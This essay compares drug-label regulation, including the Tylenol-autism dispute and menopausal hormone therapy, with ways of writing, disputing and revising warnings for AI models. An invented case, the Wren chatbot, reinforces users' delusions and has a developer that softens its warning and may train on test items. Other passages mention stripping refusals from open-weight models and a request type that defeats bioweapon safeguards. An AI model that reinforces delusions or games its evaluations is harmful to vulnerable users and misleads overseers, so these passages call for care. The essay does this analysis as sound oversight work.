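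Acetaminophen, the active ingredient in Tylenol, is the standard first treatment for pain and fever in pregnancy. On 22 September 2025 the FDA announced that it had begun changing the drug's label because evidence suggested that use in pregnancy may be associated with autism and ADHD in children. It acknowledged that nobody had established a causal link and that other studies contradicted the association. President Trump went further that day, telling pregnant women, "Taking Tylenol is not good" (The Public's Radio, *Pregnant women in ERs took less Tylenol after Trump autism warning*).

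Officials had some evidence for a warning. Consultant360's *Federal Officials Plan Label Change on the Risk of Acetaminophen Use* reports that they cited a Mount Sinai and Harvard review of more than 40 observational studies. But women who take acetaminophen often have a fever, an infection or severe pain, and may differ genetically from women who don't. Any of these differences could affect a child's development. The Medical Letter, a bulletin on drugs, added that no professional organisation had endorsed a "consensus statement" the health department relied on, and that critics accused it of misrepresenting studies.

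A Swedish study of nearly 2.5 million children partly addressed this problem by comparing siblings whose mother had taken the drug in one pregnancy but not the other. Its hazard ratio for autism was 0.98, where 1 means no difference. Sibling comparisons remove many shared family influences, but not whatever changed between the pregnancies. In May 2025, FDA epidemiologists counted this study among the most rigorous. They concluded that the data were "insufficient to support a causal association at this time", according to Kenvue, which quoted their review.

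Later research has mostly weakened the case for a warning. *Acetaminophen in pregnancy shows no link to autism or ADHD, again* (Cunningham, 2026) reports on another sibling study that found no link. *The stronger the evidence, the weaker the link* (Dolan, 2026) describes a review in which the associations shrank when researchers focused on the best studies, though small associations remained in some analyses.

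The timing suggests political influence but does not prove it. In mid-August 2025 the FDA still said on its website that it had found no clear evidence of harm from appropriate use of the drug. Kenvue says that Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, contacted it on 1 September to say he believed the drug was associated with autism. Three weeks later the FDA announced the label change. Kenvue is an interested party, but it relied heavily on the agency's own documents, which outsiders can check.

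The announcement affected patients before anyone had changed the label. Emergency departments' orders of acetaminophen for pregnant patients fell by 10%, while orders for comparable women who were not pregnant stayed the same. The study used records from more than 1,600 hospitals, but these did not show whether doctors or patients had become more reluctant to use the drug. Nor could the study separate the effect of the FDA's cautious wording from that of the president's blunt advice. Orders were returning to normal by December, and the label had still not changed when The Public's Radio reported the results.

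The formal process for changing labels may have partly protected Tylenol's label, but it could not stop the president from giving medical advice on television. Kenvue argued in a 42-page objection that the FDA had to follow a set legal procedure before it could order new text. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Tylenol Warning Kicks Off Label Change Drugmaker May Fight* (2025) noted that the company's chance to dispute the change depended on details of the FDA's plan.

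Kenvue's conduct also tests the claim that lawsuits make companies warn too much. The company opposed the new warning even though parents were trying to revive more than 500 lawsuits over the same alleged risk. It argued that excessive warnings would discourage women from treating dangerous fevers. That may be right, but a new warning could also have reduced sales and looked like an admission.

#### Menopausal hormone therapy

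In the same autumn the FDA moved to weaken a warning on hormone therapy, which relieves hot flushes and other symptoms of menopause. The labels had carried boxed warnings since a large placebo-controlled trial, the Women's Health Initiative, reported in 2002 that women taking oestrogen with a progestin had more breast cancer, heart disease and strokes. The participants were 63 on average, older than most women who start treatment for menopausal symptoms.

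Experts called for changes to menopausal hormone therapy labels at an FDA panel in July 2025, according to Healio's *FDA approves revised hormone therapy black box warning for menopause treatments* (2026). The agency began removing the boxed warnings in November, after reviewing the scientific literature. The ASCO Post's *FDA Approves Labeling Changes to Menopausal Hormone Therapy Products* reports that 29 companies submitted new labels at the FDA's request. In February 2026 the FDA approved the first six, which no longer mention heart disease, breast cancer or probable dementia in a boxed warning.

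The FDA's reasons are respectable. It believes fear of cancer and heart disease has led millions of women to avoid a useful treatment. FDA's *Hormone Replacement Therapies Can Help Women with Bothersome Menopausal Symptoms* (2026) explains that the agency did not ask companies to remove heart disease and breast cancer from the ordinary warnings. Products that contain only oestrogen and act on the whole body keep a boxed warning about cancer of the womb lining.

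The evidence for younger women is incomplete. The Medical Letter expects the new labels to increase hormone use among women around menopause, and would welcome long-term data on the safety of common products for them. With varenicline, by contrast, the FDA waited for a large trial designed to answer the disputed question before it removed the boxed warning. The hormone decision was probably a reasonable correction for women close to menopause, but the FDA made it on weaker evidence than it had required for varenicline.

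The decision also shows a weakness in the drug system. Regulators normally resist companies' requests for milder warnings, but here the regulator asked for the milder text, and the companies had no commercial reason to object. The same was probably true of OxyContin's reassuring claim about abuse. Whoever has the final say over AI warnings should therefore have to hear from someone outside both the company and the agency before weakening one.

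### The alternatives to a regulator

The strongest argument for letting developers decide is that they can be more candid than any official would require. Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 disclosed mistakes that no law obliged it to reveal. A developer can also correct a warning within hours, and its users need not worry that a politician has changed the text. It also can't use official approval to deflect criticism, as Purdue's sales representatives could. But a candid developer can stop disclosing problems the next year, and readers would have trouble telling whether it had any to report. When OpenAI interpreted its own safety framework in its favour, critics could complain but not change the result.

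An independent reviewer does not sell a product or answer to a minister, and it can publish its disagreements, which FDA reviewers seldom do. But someone has to choose the reviewer, pay it and give it access. METR's terms left those matters largely to the developers, and a developer that could choose freely among reviewers might choose a lenient one. A law could assign reviewers, guarantee their access and make their decisions binding. They would then need an appeals process, published reasons and rules on conflicts of interest, which would make them close to a regulator. An outside reviewer differs more from a regulator, and is probably more useful, when it can publish a dissent but cannot dictate the wording of warnings.

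Courts are independent of both the company and the agency. They can order companies to hand over internal documents, compensate injured people, and deal with hazards regulators did not foresee. The Tylenol litigation shows both the benefits and the drawbacks of this independence. A trial judge dismissed the parents' suits after rejecting their expert witnesses, but in July 2026 a federal appeals court revived more than 500 of them, according to Claims Journal's *US Appeals Court Revives Hundreds of Private Lawsuits Linking Tylenol to Autism* (2026). Judge Guido Calabresi wrote that the experts had offered acceptable interpretations of evidence about which scientists "may, and in fact do, disagree". He stressed that the court was not deciding whether the drug causes autism. The court later refused to reconsider, according to Law360's *2nd Circ. Denies Rehearing In Tylenol Autism Suits*.

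It makes sense to let a jury hear respectable scientists on both sides. But under the ruling, Kenvue could eventually have to pay for omitting a warning that the best recent studies do not support, and another jury could find for the company on similar facts. A company learns from a verdict that its text was inadequate, but not what to write instead, and it learns this only after somebody has claimed an injury.

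Legislatures have the best claim to decide questions of value, such as how much risk to children is acceptable. They debate in public, voters can remove their members, and they can bind regulators as well as companies. But they are badly suited to writing the warnings themselves. When California replaced its rules on reminders for minors, it left a six-month gap that a regulator could have closed with a short notice. Legislators can also bargain away the most important part of a bill, as they did with the requirement to send every audit of a children's chatbot to the attorney general.

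Every arrangement except leaving the decision to the developer would still need legislation. A federal regulator would especially need a clear law because, as AI Now notes, courts have not had to defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous law since 2024. If Congress left it unclear whether the regulator could order warnings, the first company to receive an order could ask a judge to decide. Even under a clear law, a mandatory warning would have to satisfy the First Amendment because it is compelled speech.

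### Four hard cases

#### A grave risk that nobody has confirmed

Suppose a chatbot has 10 million regular users, and its developer receives 30 reports of people who developed delusions after months of long conversations. If 20 in every 100,000 people develop such an illness each year, about 2,000 of the users would become ill in a year even without the chatbot. The 30 reports therefore cannot show that the chatbot caused any of the delusions. They also do not show that it is safe, because most people who became ill would never have contacted the company.

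The developer sees reports of harm first but has the least reason to publicise them. A court could later punish it for staying silent, which gives it some reason to disclose the harm, or to add a vague warning to protect itself. A legislature would probably act only after a scandal, and might then require a warning that stayed in force even if research found the product safe. An outside reviewer with access to the reports could publish its doubts quickly, but could not ensure that users saw them.

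A regulator could require the developer to state how many reports it has received, say that nobody yet knows whether the chatbot contributed, and tell users and their families what to watch for. That warning would be accurate however the research turned out. But officials might leave out the uncertainty, as Trump did with Tylenol. A regulator is the best choice here only if it must publish its reasons and set a date for reviewing the warning.

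#### A warning that would help attackers

Suppose a developer discovers that one kind of request defeats its model's safeguards against helping with biological weapons. Deployers need to know that the safeguards can fail, but publishing the method would help attackers bypass them. The public warning could state the weakness and its consequences but leave out the method. The UK AI Security Institute's findings on GPT-5.5 show that testers can reveal that such an attack exists without publishing instructions.

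The developer can write a model's risk warning, but readers could not tell whether it had removed details because they were dangerous or because they were embarrassing. An outside reviewer that had read both the full and published versions could tell them, as METR has already done for several redactions. A regulator could also order the developer to restore a passage, but it would then hold secrets that attackers might try to steal. A legislature can decide in advance who may see the full text, but it cannot judge individual cuts. Courts can examine secret evidence in private, but usually long after the warning was needed.

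Officials can also misuse secrecy. The dispute over Claude Fable involved claims that somebody had bypassed its safeguards, and Cato complained that the public learned of those claims only through the press. A government that restricts a model can explain what kind of harm it fears without revealing the method of attack. For this case, the safest arrangement is for a regulator to decide on the warning's text and for an outside reviewer to be able to say publicly whether the cuts were justified.

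#### A model that anyone can modify

Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works, so that anyone can download and change it. A user can retrain such a model to remove its refusals, then share the altered copy without the original warning. Javorsky concedes that openly available systems would be nearly impossible to regulate, but adds that only a few companies can afford to build the most advanced ones.

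None of the five decision-makers can control what accompanies every copy of a downloadable model. A regulator could make the original developer test the model with its safeguards removed and publish the results before release, since no single order can affect all later users after that. An outside reviewer could download the model and repeat the tests without permission. A developer acting alone might report only how the model behaves with its safeguards in place, which would tell people little about altered copies.

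Courts could hold a business responsible if it sold a modified version without a warning, but they could do little about an anonymous hobbyist or a company abroad. A legislature would have to decide how much someone must change a model before it counts as a new product with a new author. The Ada Lovelace Institute proposes that businesses tell users which model their product relies on, and that hosting sites remove harmful models. Both measures would help, but people could still share copies directly.

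#### A model that changes every week

A standard ten-month drug review would span about 43 weekly updates, and even a 30-day review would always be about four versions behind. Some updates matter a great deal. OpenAI's scores on conversations about mental health improved so much between August and October 2025 that a warning based on the August figure would soon have been far too severe. If an update had made the model worse, a mild warning could have become dangerous.

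Only the developer can revise warnings this quickly. If it also had the final say, it could weaken a warning months before outsiders discovered why. A regulator could let the developer strengthen a warning immediately but require approval to weaken one, as the FDA does with drugs. Users would sometimes see outdated warnings, but these would usually be too cautious.

An outside reviewer would need continuous access to keep up with new versions, perhaps by placing staff inside the company, as METR has at Anthropic. California's legislature chose audits every two years for children's chatbots, but a model updated weekly would go through about 100 versions between scheduled audits. A court would first have to establish which version the injured person used and what the warning said that day. Unless the law requires developers to keep old models and warnings, that evidence may no longer exist.

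## How an AI warning could be written, disputed and revised: a worked example

If an AI model changes every week, its warning needs a fixed format so that readers can find what is new. Researchers and regulators have proposed several formats, mostly for medicine.

### What existing formats ask for

Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the model card in 2019 as a short standard document on a model's intended uses, test results, risks and limitations. Developers adopted the card but often left out the risks. *RiskRAG* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) examined 450,000 cards on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and found that only 14% mentioned risks. Of those, 96% repeated text from a small set of other cards, and copied text doesn't explain how a particular model fails. Anyone can publish a model on the site, so these figures are weak evidence about the largest companies.

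Large developers also leave gaps in what they disclose. The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, in which researchers at Stanford and elsewhere score major developers out of 100, reported an average of 40, down from 58 the year before. Part of the fall may reflect new questions and newly added companies. Developers disclosed least about training data, computing power, and how people use the models after release and the effects of that use. The last gap matters most for warnings, because tests alone cannot show how many users come to harm.

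Marzyeh Ghassemi of MIT and Elaine Nsoesie of Boston University based their "responsible-use labels" for medical AI on the drug label. Ghassemi told MIT News that a label could cover approved and unapproved uses, completed studies, side effects, warnings and "ingredients", which include the training data. Her example was a model that turns patients' notes into billing codes. If its developer disclosed that it overbills for certain conditions, a hospital would know not to use it to decide who sees a specialist. This format suits a tool with one use. A general chatbot has too many uses for a short list of approved ones, so its warning has to describe the situations in which it fails.

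The FDA also published draft guidance in January 2025 on what companies should submit for approval of medical devices that use AI (King & Spalding, *FDA Releases Draft Guidance on Submission Recommendations for AI-Enabled Device Software Functions*, 2025). According to the FDA's own summary, the draft covers maintenance as well as design. In August 2026 the FDA (2026) asked for comments on devices that use generative AI, including how to monitor them once they are on sale. A chatbot not marketed for a medical purpose would probably fall outside both documents.

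One US format did become compulsory. From January 2025, developers of federally certified health-record software had to give users 31 facts about any predictive tool they supplied with it, such as a sepsis alert. These included who funded the tool, what data it was trained on, how well it performed and its known risks. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which runs the certification programme, then proposed to repeal the requirement. California's attorney general objected that the requirement was one of the most significant federal guardrails on medical AI, according to HealthLeaders' *The Feds Want to Rollback AI Transparency Rules* (2026).

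In October 2026, ONC finalised the complete repeal of the model-card requirement, although it cut only 14 of the programme's 60 criteria after proposing to cut 34 (Pennic, 2026, *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*). The repeal takes effect on 28 December.

Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) summarises the reasons for the repeal. ONC said that clinicians rarely opened the cards while treating patients, that compliance discouraged investment, and that other federal rules covered the safety of algorithms. A large majority of public comments opposed the repeal, and some pointed out that the cards' real readers were the hospital staff who choose and supervise software. The commenters had the better argument, because a card can keep a hospital from buying the wrong tool even if no doctor opens it at the bedside. Hospitals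 can still demand the same facts in their contracts, though a small one may lack the bargaining power to get them.

Rao and colleagues worked with 16 developers and concluded that a risk report should identify risks specific to the model, present them clearly, rank them, tie them to real uses and say what to do about each. In *Impact Assessment Card*, Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues (2025) asked 235 people to write an email for or against a proposed AI system, using either a short card or a full report. Those with the card finished faster and wrote better emails. The paper also cites evidence that people who struggle with numbers understand "3 out of 10" better than "30%". Both teams tested formats they had designed themselves, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

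### Twelve failures in a thousand conversations

The case that follows is invented, including the company, the model and every figure.

A developer is about to release a chatbot model called Wren 4. Its testers run 1,000 long conversations with simulated users who hold a delusion, such as the belief that a neighbour controls their thoughts. Psychiatrists read the transcripts. In 12 of them, Wren agreed with the belief and offered new reasons to hold it. In 1,000 short conversations with the same simulated users, it did so twice.

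The failure rate in long conversations is 12 ÷ 1,000, or 1.2%. Another 1,000 conversations would probably give a slightly different rate, so the developer should also report a 95% interval, here about 0.7% to 2.1%. This is the range of underlying rates that fit the result reasonably well. The calculation assumes that the conversations are independent. If the testers had generated them all from 20 scripts, and ten of the 12 failures had come from one script, the interval would be too narrow.

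A test with no failures would not have proved Wren safe. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in 1,000 conversations is (1 − *p*)^1000, which is 5% when *p* is about 0.3%. A developer with a perfect score could therefore rule out only failure rates above about 3 in 1,000, with 95% confidence. At that rate, a million similar conversations would contain about 3,000 failures.

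The interval also doesn't account for differences between the test and real use. Most people who talk to Wren have no delusion, so the rate across all conversations should be much lower than 1.2%. But someone who does have one may come back every night for months, and the product may store what they said before. If each long conversation carried an independent 1.2% chance of failure, a person with 50 of them would have about a 45% chance of at least one failure. One person's conversations are not independent, so the 45% only illustrates how a small rate can add up.

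Drug trials have a milder form of this problem, because volunteers differ from ordinary patients. The Wren test is closer to an animal study, since no person took part. It is good evidence that the hazard exists, but a poor basis for estimating how many people it will hurt.

### A softened warning and a sound one

The developer's first draft for the system card reads:

> In rare cases, extended conversations may lead Wren to be overly supportive of a user's unusual beliefs. Wren handles sensitive topics better than our previous models. Users should exercise caution.

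The developer could defend every sentence of this, but the passage makes the risk seem smaller than the test results do. A sound version would read:

> Wren can reinforce delusions, especially in long conversations. In tests with simulated users who already held a delusion, it agreed with the false belief and added to it in 12 of 1,000 long conversations (95% interval: 7 to 21) and 2 of 1,000 short ones. We do not know how often this happens with real users, or how often it leads to harm. People who have had psychosis or mania may be at greater risk, but we have not tested this. Deployers should watch for signs of delusion, limit the length of conversations that show them, and direct the user to human help.

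"Overly supportive of unusual beliefs" makes the failure sound like too much kindness. A deployer skimming the card might not realise that the warning concerns mental illness, whereas "reinforce delusions" is hard to misread.

"Rare" could mean one in 100 or one in a million. At the measured rate, the owner of a companionship app that hosts 100,000 conversations a month like those in the test should expect about 1,200 failures a month, but could not work that out from the word "rare". This is why the FDA asks for a numerical estimate where one exists.

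The claim about previous models may be true, but it makes the hazard sound less serious without helping anyone manage it. The comparison between long and short conversations is more useful because it gives deployers a reason to limit conversation length. The gap between 12 and 2 is also unlikely to be chance.

The softened draft leaves out what the developer doesn't know. The sound version states that the rate among real users is unknown, much as Zoloft's label says that nobody knows whether the added risk lasts beyond four months. It also mentions a group that may be at greater risk, without claiming evidence about that group.

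The FDA tells drug companies to replace phrases like "Users should exercise caution" with a specific step. The phrase is especially weak here, since a person with a delusion is badly placed to be cautious about it. The sound version of the warning makes deployers responsible for precautions, since they are able to take them.

### Where the warning goes

The full text belongs in the system card, among the detailed warnings, and the summary should have a one-line entry giving the page number. Drug labels link their summaries to the details in the same way. It is debatable whether Wren's warning should start at the top, in the equivalent of a boxed warning. A drug's boxed warning ordinarily requires clinical data, though serious toxicity in animals can be enough. Here the evidence comes only from simulated users and there are no known injuries, so starting with an ordinary warning seems right.

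The **usage policy** needs a rule and a reason:

> Anyone who offers Wren as a companion must check for signs of delusion and show users the notice below. Wren sometimes reinforces delusions in long conversations. The test results are in the system card.

The reason helps a deployer with a product the developer did not foresee, such as a game in which Wren plays a prophet. Drug labels have no close equivalent of this rule, because US doctors may lawfully prescribe a drug for uses not on its label and the company cannot stop them. An AI developer can write conditions into its contracts and cut off a deployer that ignores them.

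The **user notice** has to be much shorter:

> Long chats with this AI can strengthen false beliefs. Before you act on something it has told you, talk to a person you trust.

The notice leaves out the figure of 12 in 1,000, which most users would misread as their own risk, and links to a page with the figures. The deployer should show the notice when a conversation is long and contains signs of delusion, since people soon stop noticing a permanent banner. The comparison with drug warnings is weakest here, because the notice may be the only advice the user gets. Someone who believes he is under surveillance might take a sudden pop-up as proof. The developer should therefore test the wording with people who have recovered from psychosis, and write a separate page for families, who may notice a problem first.

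### A dispute that lasts two weeks

Suppose a regulator has the power to decide the final wording of a warning. No US agency has this power over AI warnings, but the steps would be similar with another kind of reviewer. The timetable is shorter than the FDA's because 90 days is a large part of a model's life.

| Day | What happens | Drug rule behind it | Where the comparison fails |
|---|---|---|---|
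| 0 | The developer submits its draft, the transcripts and notes tying each claim to evidence | A sponsor annotates its draft label in the same way | Drug trials follow established designs; tests for delusion have no agreed method |
| 4 | The reviewer objects in writing and proposes other words | The FDA returns a marked-up label, with reasons for major changes | FDA staff have had months to study the drug |
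| 9 | The developer accepts the words or answers the objection | A company has 30 days to answer an FDA letter about a new risk | In 30 days, Wren might change four times |
| 10 | If Wren is on sale, a provisional warning appears | A company may strengthen a label before the FDA approves the text | The drug company chooses to do this; here the reviewer can insist |
| 14 | The reviewer decides and publishes its reasons | The FDA can order specific wording in a specific place | The FDA keeps its letters about a single drug confidential |
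| 19 | Last day for an appeal, which a separate panel must decide within 14 days | A company has five days to appeal against an FDA order | The FDA's draft guidance sets no deadline for its own answer |

The reviewer objects to "rare", to the missing figures and to the sentence about previous models. But its proposed text, which begins "Wren can cause psychosis", claims too much. The developer replies that the simulated users already had delusions, so the test cannot show that Wren causes them. It also argues that readers will mistake 1.2% for the rate in everyday use.

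The reviewer should accept the first point and replace "cause" with "reinforce". It can address the second by keeping the figure and describing the simulated users next to it. An accurate warning can result from a dispute in which both first drafts were wrong, which is a good reason to give the developer a real chance to reply.

The developer also complains that its rivals publish no figure for delusions, so an honest warning will make Wren look worse than chatbots that may fail more often. Drug makers make the same complaint when their product has a boxed warning and a similar drug doesn't. The reviewer cannot fix this within a single dispute, but it can ask the other developers to run the same test, and it should say in its reasons whether it will.

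The provisional warning contains the test results, which nobody disputes, and a line saying that the two sides are still discussing the rest. The developer could gain by stalling if the warning expired on day 14, but a slow reviewer would have no reason to finish if it stayed up indefinitely. A workable compromise is to keep the warning up until a decision is made, but let the developer publish its objection alongside it after the deadline. New drugs don't need a provisional label because nobody can sell them until the text is settled.

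The published reasons should include both first drafts and the changes made to them. If the reviewer refuses a warning, it should state whether it doubts the risk or objects only to the wording, which the FDA's letter about Fosamax left unclear.

### Revision after new incidents

Six weeks after the release, the company behind a companionship app built on Wren tells the developer about five users whom doctors have treated for delusions. The company has transcripts for two of them, and Wren endorsed the user's delusion in both. Five cases cannot establish that Wren made anyone ill, but the transcripts show that the failure also happens with real people, and the warning doesn't mention that.

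The developer should add the reports the same day, say that nobody yet knows whether Wren contributed, and move the warning to the top of the system card. It needs no permission to do this. Two drug rules support this step. One requires manufacturers to revise a label once there is reasonable evidence of a significant hazard, and the other lets them strengthen a warning before the FDA has approved the wording. The drug rules appear to leave boxed warnings to the FDA, but an AI developer should be free to raise a warning to the highest rank, and the reviewer can move it down later if the evidence is too weak.

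A developer can also have better evidence than a drug company, which seldom knows exactly what happened to a patient. The developer can read what the model wrote if somebody kept the transcript and users' privacy permits a review. Such records have proved useful in a trial in which Medicare, the US health programme for older people, uses AI to review requests for treatment. In Texas the AI approved 62% of requests, and 84% were approved after clinicians reviewed them, according to Nonalgorithmic. Outsiders learned this only because the government kept records and a campaign group sued to get them. Wren's deployers should likewise record how many conversations their safeguards flag and what human reviewers conclude.

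The companionship app's operator may strengthen its own user notice without waiting for the developer. Copying the rule that stops makers of generic drugs from adding a warning would be a mistake, because the operator knows the app's users better than the developer does. But the operator should not be able to remove or weaken the developer's text.

Two months later the developer releases Wren 4.1, which fails in 3 of the original 1,000 long conversations, and asks to weaken the warning. The reviewer should not rely on that result alone, because the developer may have trained the model on those conversations. The reviewer writes 3,000 new ones, and Wren 4.1 fails in nine, a rate of 0.3% with an interval of about 0.2% to 0.6%. This interval is entirely below the earlier one.

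As with drugs, the developer cannot weaken the warning without approval. The reviewer first hears from psychiatrists who work for neither side. It accepts the new figure but keeps the five reports, because a better test score does not explain what happened to those users.

The comparison with drugs fails here, which affects every later step. When the FDA removed varenicline's boxed warning, it had new evidence about the same drug. In this case the model itself has changed, and some deployers will still be running Wren 4, so the milder warning must apply only to Wren 4.1.

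A public log can keep the versions apart. Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprints of Trust*, propose giving each AI safety hazard a permanent identifier, as security researchers already do for software flaws, and keeping a running record of the flaws that developers have fixed. For Wren's hazard, the log might look like this:

| Warning | Applies to | Change | Evidence | Who agreed |
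|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | Wren 4 | First settled text | 12 failures in 1,000 long test conversations | Reviewer, after the dispute |
| 1.1 | Wren 4 | Five reports added; warning moved to the top | Reports from one deployer, with two transcripts | Developer at once; reviewer afterwards |
| 2.0 | Wren 4.1 only | Lower rate; reports kept | 9 failures in 3,000 new test conversations | Reviewer, after hearing outside psychiatrists |

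US drug labels list recent major changes in their opening summary, a practice worth copying. But a label shows only the current wording, and someone who used Wren in its first month may need to prove how the warning was worded then. The log should keep every old version in full, with its dates.

Deployers also need to know when the text has changed. Drug companies write to doctors, but a developer can do better because it has a technical connection to every business that uses its model through its servers. It could send each change to a named safety contact, in a form that software can also read, and require confirmation within two days. If a deployer does not reply, the developer could have the model include the user notice in its answers, whereas a drug company cannot change the leaflets already in pharmacies. None of this works for a business that has downloaded the model and runs it on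 its own computers. The developer may not even know the business exists, so the business would have to check the public log itself.
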